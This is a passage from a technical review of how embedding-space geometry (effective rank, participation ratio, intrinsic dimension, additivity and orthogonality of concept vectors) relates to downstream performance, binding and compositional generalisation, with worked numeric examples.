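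Many phrases have both an idiomatic and a literal reading, so a list of idioms is not enough to test whether embeddings separate the two. A "fish story" can be a big lie or a tale about fish. He et al. avoided this problem by choosing, for each compound, three sentences that use it in the same sense, but in ordinary text every occurrence would need a label.

The right choice also depends on what the encoder is for. Wold and colleagues leave open whether sensitivity to idioms is desirable. They point out that a model may need the separate words to understand a playful variant such as "it's raining tigers and wolves", which a list of fixed phrases is unlikely to include.

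## Does the overall shape of an embedding space say how good it is?

The structural tests so far need prepared material, such as lists of parts, overlap sentences or idioms with their synonyms. Other criteria need only the embeddings of a large sample of inputs, treated as a cloud of points. They are based on the idea that an encoder preserves more distinctions when it spreads its inputs over many directions than when it confines them to a few.

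### Measuring a cloud of points

Most shape measures start from the variances of the points along D directions, where D is the number of dimensions. The first is the direction in which the points vary most, and each later one is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variances along these directions, λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_D, are the eigenvalues of the points' covariance matrix, largest first.

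For four points at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the horizontal variance is (9 + 9) / 4 = 4.5 and the vertical variance is (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. The participation ratio is the square of the variances' sum divided by the sum of their squares:

(4.5 + 0.5)² / (4.5² + 0.5²) = 25 / 20.5 = 1.22

It would be 2 if the two variances were equal and 1 if all the points lay on a line, so it estimates how many directions the cloud really uses. Other measures summarise the same spread differently:

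| Measure | Formula | Four points |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropy score | 1 − λ₁ / Σλᵢ | 0.10 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | 1.22 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλⱼ | 1.38 |
| RankMe | The same, with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 1.75 |

The σᵢ are the singular values of the table of embeddings. When the embeddings are centred on the origin, the σᵢ are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so here the σᵢ are in the ratio 3 to 1.

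These values can depend on whether we first subtract the mean or rescale the coordinates. If we add (20, 0) to every point, RankMe falls to 1.16, because it doesn't subtract the mean, while the other three values stay the same. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a comparison of layers in video models, gives every coordinate the same variance before computing the effective rank, which would raise the effective rank of these four points to 2. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) found that rank can seem to rise or fall as a small language model deteriorates, depending on whether we subtract the mean. The rise occurred with only one kind of damage, duplicated training data.

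Alignment and uniformity, which Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola introduced in 2020, apply to embeddings of length 1:

alignment = average of ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² over matching pairs

uniformity = log of the average of exp(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs

Alignment measures how far apart the embeddings of a matching pair are, such as two crops of one photograph. Uniformity measures how unevenly the embeddings are spread, so lower values are better for both. An encoder that puts every input at the same point has a perfect alignment of 0 but the worst possible uniformity, which is also 0.

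According to *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026), Wang and Isola reported that uniformity agreed strongly with downstream performance. The RankMe paper followed in 2023, claiming that a higher effective rank indicates better downstream performance.

Apart from alignment, these measures depend only on where the points are, not on which input each point represents. An encoder that gave each text a random direction, as in the first section, could score well on them, so a good shape is at most a useful sign of a good encoder.

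### How well does shape alone predict scores?

Arputharaj and colleagues computed several of these measures for 260 vision models and compared them with accuracy on six image-classification datasets. With a fitted linear readout, the rank correlation between RankMe and accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.46. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.56.

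Some of this relationship probably comes from the number of coordinates in the vectors. A vector with more coordinates can have a higher rank, and it also gives a linear readout more coordinates to use. When the researchers divided RankMe by the number of coordinates, its positive correlation with readout accuracy disappeared on all six datasets. On satellite images, the correlation fell from 0.42 to −0.55.

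The readout can also create a correlation. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest correlated with readout accuracy at 0.55 on the satellite images, and less strongly but still positively on the other datasets. Its correlation with the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy was close to zero on four of the six datasets. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute the correlation with readout accuracy to the numerical method that fitted the readout, which is sensitive to this ratio.

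*From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) measured 27 text embedding models on 11 retrieval datasets and found that no single shape measure explained retrieval performance. It then combined many measures, including effective rank, uniformity and clustering, into one list of numbers per embedding space. A model trained on these lists predicted retrieval scores on new datasets with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Effective rank contributed most to the predictions.

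This prediction may depend less on shape than it seems to. The researchers held out datasets but not encoders, so the model was trained on each encoder's scores on other datasets. In another experiment, they used the same lists to identify which of the 27 encoders produced a space, and were right 55% of the time, against 4% for guessing. The model's predictions could therefore come partly from identifying the encoder and its usual score. Holding out whole families of encoders would test this.

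Even a reliable correlation between rank and performance wouldn't mean that raising the rank improves a model. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) studied the effective rank of the matrix that turns a language model's final vectors into word predictions, and concluded that good training settings produce both good performance and high rank. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could raise the rank while making the model worse.

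### Measures that use matched texts

Measures that use information about which texts belong together give much higher correlations. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues tested 25 embedding models on five MTEB tasks made of paired texts, such as questions and their answers. Their first measure, neighbourhood retention, compares the ten nearest neighbours of one text with the ten nearest neighbours of its partner. If the two lists share five texts, they contain 15 different texts in total, so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

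The second measure looks for a consistent difference between the two sides. Independent component analysis re-describes the embeddings by 32 directions chosen to vary as independently of one another as possible. The researchers subtract the embeddings of each pair, average the absolute difference in each direction, and calculate how concentrated the differences are. If English and French sentences differ mainly along one "language" direction, the result is a sharp peak. The table gives rank correlations with benchmark scores across the models:

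| Task | Neighbourhood retention | Sharpness of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Matching translations (10 languages) | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Science questions and answers | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Web questions and answers (13 languages) | 0.62 to 0.95 | −0.16 to 0.76 |
| Documents and summaries | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Contradictory statements (4 languages) | −0.23 to 0.39 | 0.41 to 0.71 |

The correlation of 0.97 is less surprising than it looks, because retention uses the benchmark's own pairs and so overlaps heavily with the task. To match translations well, an encoder must place a sentence near its translation, and two texts at almost the same point have almost the same neighbours. The second measure also depends on the pairing. When Myntti and colleagues matched English sentences with the wrong Greek ones before subtracting, the correlation between peak and score fell from 0.90 to 0.22.

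The mixture of models also contributes to the high correlations. Several models were built only for English, so they are likely to do badly on both the measure and the task in Finnish or Greek. For web questions, the correlation with retention is 0.62 in English and at least 0.86 in every other language. But the mixture can't fully explain the high correlations, since the science questions are in English and their correlation is 0.89.

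Retention isn't always desirable. With the contradictory statements, an encoder scores higher on the benchmark when it places the two texts of a pair far apart, so there is no reason for them to have the same neighbours.

Inkiriwang, Bölücü and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need All Those Dimensions?*, use a different reference, the encoder's original embeddings. To predict which methods of shortening vectors do the least harm, they compressed embeddings from three encoders (GloVe, BERT and E5) in many ways, measured how much of the original geometry each method preserved, and compared the results with scores on 21 MTEB datasets.

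Their new spectral measure, EOSₖ, works in three steps:

1. Remove the k strongest directions from the original and the compressed embeddings. The experiments used k = 1.
2. In each space, find the main patterns of variation across the sentences that remain. Each pattern has one number per sentence, so the two sets are comparable even though the vectors differ in length.
3. Compute how far the two sets of patterns overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

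The first step removes the top direction because, in a crowded space, one direction can dominate without helping any task. As printed, the algorithm doesn't subtract the mean first, so in such a space this direction will be close to the vector that all sentences share. Removing it raised the correlation with retrieval scores from 0.38 to 0.57 for BERT and from 0.12 to 0.54 for E5. For GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, it lowered the correlation for all four task types.

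An older measure did better than EOSₖ for every encoder and every type of task. It takes the nearest neighbours of each point, rotates and rescales the compressed neighbourhood to fit the original as closely as possible, and measures the remaining mismatch. Its correlation with clustering scores was 0.90 for BERT and 0.86 for E5. This is good evidence that local geometry matters when compressing a given encoder. But the measure doesn't show whether the encoder was good to begin with, because an exact copy of a poor encoder's embeddings would also get a perfect score.

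### A test of arrangement

In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) tested whether shape predicts binding. They studied 26 image encoders from seven families of training method, including CLIP and other models trained on captions, models trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and ordinary classifiers. They measured shape on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection.

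The binding task uses simple drawings of two shapes side by side. The query might show a red circle on the left and a green square on the right. The encoder's choice is the candidate, out of four, with the highest cosine similarity to the query. The correct candidate has a circle on the left and a square on the right, in two new colours. Two of the wrong candidates swap the shapes, and the third has a circle on both sides. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

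Across the 26 encoders, the correlation with binding accuracy was 0.10 for the participation ratio and 0.11 for the isotropy score. It was 0.02 for local isotropy, which is the isotropy score of a point's nearest neighbours, averaged over many points. Only the Jacobian effective rank had a strong correlation, at 0.69.

The Jacobian J of an encoder at a given picture lists how much each coordinate of the embedding changes when each pixel changes slightly. Its singular values σᵢ give the strength of the response in different directions. Despite its name, the measure has the form of a participation ratio:

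Jacobian effective rank = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ²

Suppose an encoder turns an input (x₁, x₂) into (3x₁, x₂). Its singular values are 3 and 1, so the rank is 16/10, or 1.6. If the encoder ignored x₂, the rank would be 1. Chung and Kim averaged the result over 100 pictures and tested 32 random directions of change in each, so the maximum is 32. The participation ratios in the table are divided by the number of dimensions:

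| | Participation ratio | Isotropy score | Jacobian effective rank | Binding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.11 | 0.91 | 28.8 | 44.6 |
| SwAV | 0.08 | 0.89 | 29.9 | 34.0 |
| DINOv2 (small) | 0.29 | 0.94 | 26.8 | 27.0 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| MAE (base) | 0.00 | 0.33 | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.14 | 0.91 | 21.7 | 12.6 |

Barlow Twins and CLIP have almost the same participation ratio and isotropy score, but one picks the right drawing more than three times as often as the other, so these measures of shape don't explain the difference.

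### Does sensitivity explain binding?

Chung and Kim argue that an encoder needs to respond to changes in many independent directions to encode which shape is where, and that the training method determines whether it does. Barlow Twins and VICReg, the two best encoders on the binding task, learn from pairs of altered copies of a picture, and their training penalises coordinates that duplicate one another. According to the paper, this penalty acts directly on the Jacobian, while other methods constrain it only weakly.

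The first problem with this account is that most of the scores don't show binding. An encoder that recognised the shapes but ignored both colour and position would reject the drawing with two circles and choose at random among the other three, which gives 33%. Only Barlow Twins and VICReg (43.6%) clearly exceed that, and 21 of the 26 encoders fall below the 25% expected from guessing among all four. A score of 12.6% over 500 trials is too low to be chance, so something about the wrong drawings must lead the encoder to choose them.

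Colour may explain this. The seven encoders with the highest binding scores were all trained partly by matching recoloured copies of the same picture, which teaches an encoder to ignore colour. CLIP was not trained this way. The results of a control task, in which the encoder had to detect whether two drawings in different colours had the same layout, fit this explanation. Eleven encoders, including CLIP, scored 50%, no better than chance. Five others, including Barlow Twins, scored exactly 75%. Half of the pairs had the same layout, about a quarter had a changed shape, and about a quarter had swapped shapes, so an encoder that detected every changed shape but missed every swap would score about 75%.

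Second, the correlation depends on three encoders. Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV have the highest binding scores and the highest Jacobian ranks, and are the only ones built on ResNet-50, an older type of network. Without them, the correlation with binding, calculated from the published figures, is 0.46 for the Jacobian rank and 0.48 for the participation ratio, so sensitivity no longer has an advantage over shape. SwAV is also a problem for the explanation based on training, because it has the highest Jacobian rank of all but learns by clustering, without the penalty on duplicated coordinates.

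Third, the derivation for Barlow Twins has a gap. Let z be the embedding of a picture, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be small random changes that produce the two copies. The copies' embeddings are then approximately z + Jδ₁ and z + Jδ₂, and the training penalty depends on the average of

(z + Jδ₁)(z + Jδ₂)ᵀ

If the two changes, δ₁ and δ₂, are independent and average to zero, every term in this average that contains either one also averages to zero. Only zzᵀ averaged over pictures remains, and it describes the global cloud, not the Jacobian. The paper instead takes the average to be JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the changes. Its argument works better for VICReg, which compares coordinates within one set of copies, so JΣJᵀ remains as part of the total.

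The untrained versions of the same networks had an average Jacobian rank of about 31, close to the maximum, and training lowered it in every case. If high sensitivity in many directions were enough for binding, the untrained networks would also be able to bind, but the paper doesn't report their binding scores.

The best evidence for the Jacobian rank comes from a second experiment, in which 13 versions of CLIP had to choose the right caption for a photograph over a slightly altered one in 7,511 trials. Accuracy correlated at 0.69 with the Jacobian rank, and this hardly changed after Chung and Kim controlled for architecture and for accuracy on ordinary classification. These models are much more alike than the original 26, so differences in architecture or training method are less likely to explain the correlation. But many of the altered captions add or replace an object or attribute, so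 the test covers more than arrangement.

### What is present and how it is arranged

Chung and Kim reconcile their result with the earlier successes of shape measures by distinguishing two kinds of task. In their view, global geometry captures which elements a picture contains but misses how they are arranged, and knowing the elements is often enough for classification and retrieval. They didn't measure on their own encoders whether global geometry captures the elements. Arputharaj and colleagues' classification results give this some support, though the correlations were modest.

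One encoder might add up a vector for each shape in a drawing, and another might add up a vector for each combination of shape and position, such as "circle on the left". Both can spread their embeddings widely, but only the second can distinguish a circle to the left of a square from a square to the left of a circle. A measure of overall spread won't necessarily score the second higher, particularly when the sample consists of photographs that differ in hundreds of other ways.

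A text encoder can also spread its embeddings widely and still lose word order. Matched pairs help only if they differ in the property being tested. Translations of ordinary sentences test whether an encoder preserves meaning across languages, but they rarely require it to distinguish sentences that have the same words in a different order.

### Intrinsic dimension and the structure of language

The measures so far count straight directions, but a cloud of points can also lie along a curved surface. The curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t), used earlier to arrange documents for retrieval, has equal variance in four directions, so its participation ratio is 4. But its intrinsic dimension, the number of values needed to locate a point on it, is 1, because t alone determines each point.

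A common estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Let μᵢ be the second distance divided by the first. If the points are evenly spread nearby and the intrinsic dimension is I, the share of points with μ above 2 is 2⁻ᴵ. That is half the points on a curve, a quarter on a surface, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The best estimate from N points is

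I = N / Σ log μᵢ

In the comparison of 260 vision models, intrinsic dimension was the only measure that correlated significantly with readout accuracy on all six datasets. The correlations ranged from −0.18 on scenes to −0.76 on flowers, so models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate. Models with a higher RankMe also tended to be more accurate. An encoder could have both a low intrinsic dimension and a high RankMe if it placed images on a low-dimensional surface that bends through many directions.

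Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, found this combination in language models. The intrinsic dimension of the models' internal vectors was in the tens regardless of model size. But covering 99% of the variance took thousands of straight directions, and that number grew in proportion to the number of components in each vector.

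They then tested whether intrinsic dimension reflects the input's compositionality, meaning how freely a set of sentences combines its words. They generated 17-word sentences from 12 categories of 50 words each, such as colours, animals and jobs. In one version, every category varied independently, which gave 12 free choices per sentence. In others, they tied neighbouring categories together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three free choices. For example, a given colour might always come with the same animal. Each word was equally common in every version. They also shuffled the words within each sentence to remove its meaning.

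They report that, by the end of training, intrinsic dimension reflects the complexity of meaningful combinations, while the number of straight directions reflects superficial variety in the words. In the Pythia models, intrinsic dimension changed sharply after about 1,000 training steps, when performance on language tasks also began to rise. Compositionality here means how many combinations the data contain, whereas tree reconstruction tests whether vectors are built from their parts. A model could represent all the combinations without building any vector that way. A low intrinsic dimension is not always better here, because a model that placed freely combined sentences on a three-dimensional surface would lose distinctions between them.

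Estimates of intrinsic dimension also depend on the sample. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) first found that nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions. When they used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

The reason is that occurrences of the same word cluster together. The original samples had 10,000 occurrences of each part of speech, spread over about 43 prepositions (about 230 occurrences each) but more than 2,600 nouns (fewer than four each). The estimator used each point's 128 nearest neighbours. For a preposition, these could all be the same word, so the estimate described how one word varies with context, while for a noun, nearly all had to be other nouns, so it described the whole vocabulary. With N samples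 and k neighbours, the estimate starts to shift from describing one word to describing the vocabulary when the sample contains N/k different words. Osman and colleagues confirmed this in eight language models.

The variety of final words could affect Lee and colleagues' comparison of meaningful and shuffled sentences. They took the vector at the last word of each sentence. In the meaningful sentences, that word is one of 50 jobs, but after shuffling it can be any of roughly 600 words. Osman and colleagues found that when most close neighbours end in the same word, fewer different final words give a higher intrinsic dimension. Part of any drop in dimension after shuffling could therefore come from the greater variety of final words and not from the loss of meaning. The comparison between sentences with 12, six, four and three free choices avoids this problem, because the final words are equally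 varied in each.

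## Does compositional geometry go with generalisation to new combinations?

A model generalises compositionally if it handles new combinations of familiar parts correctly, for example by recognising a blue sphere after training on only red spheres and blue cubes. No test set can contain every combination users will produce, so structural tests would be much more valuable if orderly geometry predicted this ability.

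### Early evidence from communication games

Some early evidence came from games in which two neural networks develop a code. In Andreas's version, a speaker network received two objects, each with two attributes such as colour and shape, and sent a short string of characters from which a listener network had to reconstruct both objects. He trained 100 speaker–listener pairs, withheld a third of the possible object pairs in each run, and scored each code by TRE, the error that remains when fixed parts are combined to rebuild the messages.

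Codes with a lower TRE had a smaller gap between the reward on familiar and withheld objects (r = 0.50). But they also earned less reward overall (r = 0.57 between TRE and reward). Andreas attributes this largely to trivial codes, like the constant message described earlier. A constant message also leaves almost no gap, because the listener does equally badly on both sets of objects, so trivial codes contribute to both correlations.

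But they can't be the whole explanation. Among the runs that earned more than 0.5 on withheld objects, the two correlations were still 0.60 and 0.38, so the more compositional codes lost less on new objects but tended to earn less. Codes also didn't need a low TRE to do well. Two codes with TREs of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same reward on withheld objects, 0.61 and 0.59.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, found no correlation between how compositional a code was and how well it generalised. When the set of possible inputs was large enough, the networks learned to describe new combinations anyway. However, new networks learned compositional codes more easily. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) casts doubt on even that advantage. It reports that networks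 learned some hand-written, non-compositional codes at least as fast as compositional ones and generalised from them at least as well. Its explanation is that a compositional code has no special value apart from the task. According to *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022), the tasks varied, with some listeners having to reconstruct the whole input and others only part of it or a transformed version.

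The listener in these games is a neural network, so it can learn to decode messages with little obvious structure. Many uses of embeddings rely on a linear readout, which is much less flexible, so the geometry matters more for them.

### A grid of concepts

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* asks what embeddings must look like if linear readouts are to handle new combinations. It describes each picture by k concepts, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. The combinations form a grid with nᵏ cells, and any realistic training set covers only some of them. The encoder stays fixed while each concept gets its own linear readout, trained on pictures from the covered cells. The paper sets three requirements:

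- Divisibility: the readouts' boundaries must leave a region of the space for every combination.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted training set must classify every combination correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted training sets must assign the same probabilities to every input.

Divisibility alone limits how few dimensions the embeddings can have. Three concepts with two values each have eight combinations, but three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. In general, k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has.

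The main theorem covers concepts with two values. It applies if the permitted training sets are all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half of the grid. It also applies if they are all those made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. Suppose gradient descent trains the readouts with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and the results meet all three requirements. Then the embedding of every combination must be a sum with one vector per concept,

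z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

and the change in the embedding when one concept switches value must be at right angles to the change for any other concept. The sum is the additive rule that TRE tests, here with zero error. The right angles are an extra condition.

### Three arrangements of four pictures

With two colours and two shapes, both kinds of permitted training set amount to any three of the four pictures. The theorem then implies that the four embeddings form a rectangle. The table compares a rectangle with two other arrangements:

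| | Rectangle | Slanted | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Red sphere | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Blue cube | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue sphere | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Exactly additive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missing picture always classified correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same readouts whichever picture is missing | Yes | No | No |

When a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent with cross-entropy tends towards the line farthest from the nearest examples on each side. For colour in the rectangle, this line is x = 1, whichever picture is missing.

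The slanted arrangement is also perfectly additive, since changing blue to red adds (2, 0) for both shapes. A linear readout with weights (1, −2) separates the colours perfectly, giving both red pictures a score of 2 and both blue ones a score of 0. But if the blue cube is missing from the training set, the closest pair of opposite colours is the blue sphere at (0, 0) and the red sphere at (2, 0). The boundary is again x = 1, and the blue cube, at (2, 1), falls on the red side. An encoder can therefore have a TRE of zero and still fail on a new combination.

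In the bent arrangement, the embeddings are not additive, but readouts trained on any three pictures classify the fourth correctly. Only stability fails, because the colour boundary is x = 1 when the blue sphere is left out of training and x = 1.1 when the blue cube is left out. The exact rectangle therefore depends on exact stability, which is a much stronger requirement than classifying new combinations correctly.

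### Why stability forces a rectangle

The proof is easiest to follow for the same four pictures. We can scale the colour readout so that the nearest red picture scores +1 and the nearest blue one scores −1, and the shape readout so that cubes get positive scores.

1. If the blue sphere is missing, the blue cube is the only blue picture, so it is automatically the nearest and scores −1. Every picture is the only one of its colour in some training set. Stability makes the readout the same each time, so both red pictures score exactly +1 and both blue ones −1. By the same reasoning, both cubes score +1 for shape and both spheres −1.

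2. The direction of the colour readout follows the shortest line between the two colours. When the blue cube is the only blue picture, suppose this line ends a fraction λ of the way from the red cube to the red sphere. Moving along it from blue to red changes the shape score from 1 to 1 − 2λ. When the red cube is the only red picture, suppose the line starts a fraction γ of the way from the blue cube to the blue sphere. Moving along it changes the shape score from 1 − 2γ to 1.

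3. Stability gives these two lines the same length and direction, so the shape score must change by the same amount along both, and −2λ = 2γ. Neither fraction can be negative, so both are zero, and the shortest line runs straight from the blue cube to the red cube.

4. The same argument connects the two spheres by a line of the same length and direction. Changing blue to red therefore adds the same vector to either shape, which is additivity. Moving along that vector doesn't change the shape score, so it is at right angles to the direction of the shape readout, and hence to the change from sphere to cube.

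The converse also holds in this setting. If the embeddings are additive and the concept directions are at right angles, gradient descent finds readouts that are correct for every combination and the same for every permitted training set. A set with more than half of the combinations must contain, for each concept, two pictures that differ only in that concept. The line between them is the shortest possible between pictures that differ in that concept, and it gives the readout the right direction.

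Several assumptions limit how far these results apply to real encoders. The readouts must be linear, each concept must have two values, and the stability must be exact. The proof also assumes that training has reached its limit. When the classes are separable, the readouts' weights keep growing and their probabilities drift towards 0 and 1, so the proof compares the readouts after rescaling them. The theorem also assumes that the readouts are retrained on many different training sets, whereas developers usually train an encoder once on one dataset. The paper leaves relaxed versions of stability to future work.

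### How close do trained encoders come?

The researchers measured more than two dozen image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three image collections, each containing every combination of its concepts. One collection, PUG-Animal, has 39,168 computer-generated pictures of 68 animal characters against 64 backgrounds, in three sizes and three surface textures. If the embeddings were additive, 138 concept vectors would be enough to rebuild them all. The other two collections vary properties such as the colour, shape, size and position of simple objects.

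To find the vector for a concept value such as "small", they subtracted the overall mean from the embeddings and averaged those of all pictures with that value. They then added up the vectors for each picture and calculated

R² = 1 − (squared error of the sums) / (squared distance of the embeddings from their mean)

A score of 1 means the sums are exact. The score is calculated after discarding every direction that the concept readouts didn't use and rescaling the remaining directions to equal variance. Without the rescaling, a single strong direction can dominate the score. In an invented example where the embeddings contained no information about one of two concepts, R² was 0.99 before rescaling and 0.56 afterwards.

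The trained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Concept vectors therefore account for a moderate part of the embeddings, much less than the theorem requires. As the invented example illustrates, a score near 0.5 could mean that the sums explain half of the variation in every direction, or nearly all of it in half of the directions and very little in the rest.

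To measure orthogonality, the researchers averaged the absolute cosines between concept vectors. Their method exaggerates the contrast between the averages given earlier for trained encoders, about 0.1 between different concepts and 0.54 within a concept. After centring, the vectors for a concept's values sum to zero, so the two vectors of a two-valued concept must point in opposite directions, with an absolute cosine of 1. Three evenly spread vectors have absolute cosines of 0.5. In any case, the theorem does not cover angles within a concept.

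Two random directions in 768 dimensions average about 0.03, so an average of 0.1 between concepts isn't remarkably low either. The comparison with untrained encoders is better evidence. On ImageNet-AO, whose pictures are each labelled with an adjective and a noun, the average between adjectives and nouns was 0.07 for a CLIP model and 0.49 for an untrained one. Within the trained model, the contrast between same-type and mixed pairs nearly disappears with 80 adjectives and 80 nouns, since the averages were 0.14 among adjectives and 0.10 among nouns.

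### Does the score predict accuracy on unseen combinations?

The researchers next trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations in each collection and tested them on unseen combinations. In all three collections, encoders with a higher R² tended to be more accurate. An untrained encoder had a low R² and low accuracy. The pattern held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, although it flattened where most encoders were close to perfect. It also held on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO when the researchers replaced the trained readouts with embeddings of phrases such as "a picture of a small object". The researchers plotted the relationship but didn't report a correlation coefficient.

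This is the most direct evidence so far that a structural score goes with compositional generalisation, but it has three limitations. First, the "unseen" combinations were withheld from the readout, but the encoders had already been trained on very large image collections that may have included similar ones. This is less of a concern for PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO, which appeared after the original CLIP models and contain many unnatural combinations.

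Second, R² and accuracy are not independent. R² covers only the directions that the readouts use, so badly fitted readouts could lower both. An encoder's R² does rise as its readouts get more training data, though the ranking of the encoders stays the same.

Third, a generally better encoder could score higher on both measures for unrelated reasons. Comparing encoders that are equally accurate on familiar combinations would help show whether the more additive encoders do better on new combinations. Accuracy here is also an average over separate concepts. A readout can recognise "small" and "grass texture" in a new picture without showing that the encoder represents how the concepts fit together.

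### What addition loses

The theorem assumes one value per concept in each picture. With two objects in a picture, the encoder also has to represent which colour belongs to which shape, which is the binding problem that Chung and Kim's drawings tested. Adding one vector per attribute loses this pairing. A red cube with a blue sphere gets the same sum as a red sphere with a blue cube, even if the vectors are orthogonal, because both sums add the same four vectors.

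An encoder could instead give each object its own vector and add those. Whether the sum preserves the pairing depends on how the single-object vectors are arranged. In the rectangle above, the red cube and blue sphere add up to (2, 1) + (0, 0) = (2, 1), and the red sphere and blue cube add up to (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1). Opposite corners of a rectangle always have the same sum, so an encoder that met the theorem's conditions for single objects and added objects together could never represent binding. If the blue sphere moves to (1, 0), the sums become (3, 1) and (2, 1), which preserves the pairing. The departure from additivity, which TRE counts as an error, distinguishes the two scenes.

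Separate vectors for "red on the left" and "red on the right" give the two scenes different embeddings, but a fixed linear readout still can't detect a red cube wherever it appears. If we add the readout's scores for a red cube and blue sphere in both left–right orders, the total counts each position-specific colour and shape exactly once. The same is true for a red sphere and blue cube, so the two totals are equal. The readout therefore can't score both orders of the first pairing above both orders of the second.

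### How CLIP represents two objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested both levels of addition on CLIP. They tried to rebuild the embeddings of two-object scenes first from one vector per object, then from one vector per colour, shape or other concept. The pictures showed pairs of coloured animals, and the scores are R² values for vectors that could differ by position:

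| | From object vectors | From concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, captions | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, pictures | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Untrained, captions | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Untrained, pictures | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Concept vectors account for most of CLIP's embeddings. Object vectors account for about ten percentage points more, and this small addition contains the information about which concepts are paired. Subtracting the concept vectors from the picture embeddings reduced the accuracy of newly trained readouts for single concepts from 94% to 5%, but reduced the accuracy of a readout for whole objects only from 96% to 85%. Embeddings with a high R² for concepts can therefore have good binding or none, because the pairing information barely affects the score. The untrained picture encoder showed a similar pattern, with object accuracy falling from 71% to 66%, so some of the pairing information doesn't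 depend on training.

Even if CLIP's embeddings contain the pairing of attributes with objects, CLIP often matches a picture to a caption with the attributes swapped. Uselis and colleagues suggest this happens because its picture and caption encoders have no shared rule for turning concepts into objects. They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's scene embeddings from lists of concepts, then tested the predictions on objects whose combinations the networks had not seen. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right concepts, with over 80% accuracy once the training data covered more than 30% of the objects. But for CLIP's picture encoder, they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to represent each combination in its own way, so the picture and caption embeddings of a new combination may not match.

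### Binding that generalises

Encoders that produce a single vector can avoid this failure. Uselis and colleagues trained CLIP-style pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes, written as sequences of symbols, and tested them only on objects that had never appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, the encoders had to be trained on about half of them to recognise new ones reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the largest setting, with 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on new objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects used in training went from 30% to 40%.

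The researchers then fitted simple formulas to these encoders. A sum of concept vectors predicted which concepts were present but not which objects. Adding coordinate-by-coordinate products of the concept vectors gave much better results. Across about 500 trained models, those that recognised new objects well were also the ones the product formula fitted well. The formula failed to recover objects from CLIP and DINOv2.

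A single extra coordinate is enough to show why products help. Let red and cube count as +1 and blue and sphere as −1, and set the third coordinate to half of colour times shape:

| | Colour | Shape | Half the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue sphere | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Red sphere | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Blue cube | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The vectors for the red cube and blue sphere add up to (0, 0, 1), and those for the red sphere and blue cube add up to (0, 0, −1), so the sums preserve which colour goes with which shape. The rule also applies to an object the encoder was not trained on.

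These four objects no longer form a rectangle, yet linear readouts trained on any three still classify the colour and shape of the fourth correctly. The readouts fail if the third coordinate is the whole product, 1 or −1. In this small example, a representation can therefore support both binding and compositional generalisation for single concepts, but only if its departure from additivity is neither zero nor too large.

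*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* suggests that the gap between the R² scores of 0.4 to 0.6 and a perfect score of 1 may explain why current encoders fail on compositional benchmarks. That is plausible for benchmarks with unusual combinations of an object and its attributes, but a more exact sum of word vectors wouldn't help with captions that differ only in word order.

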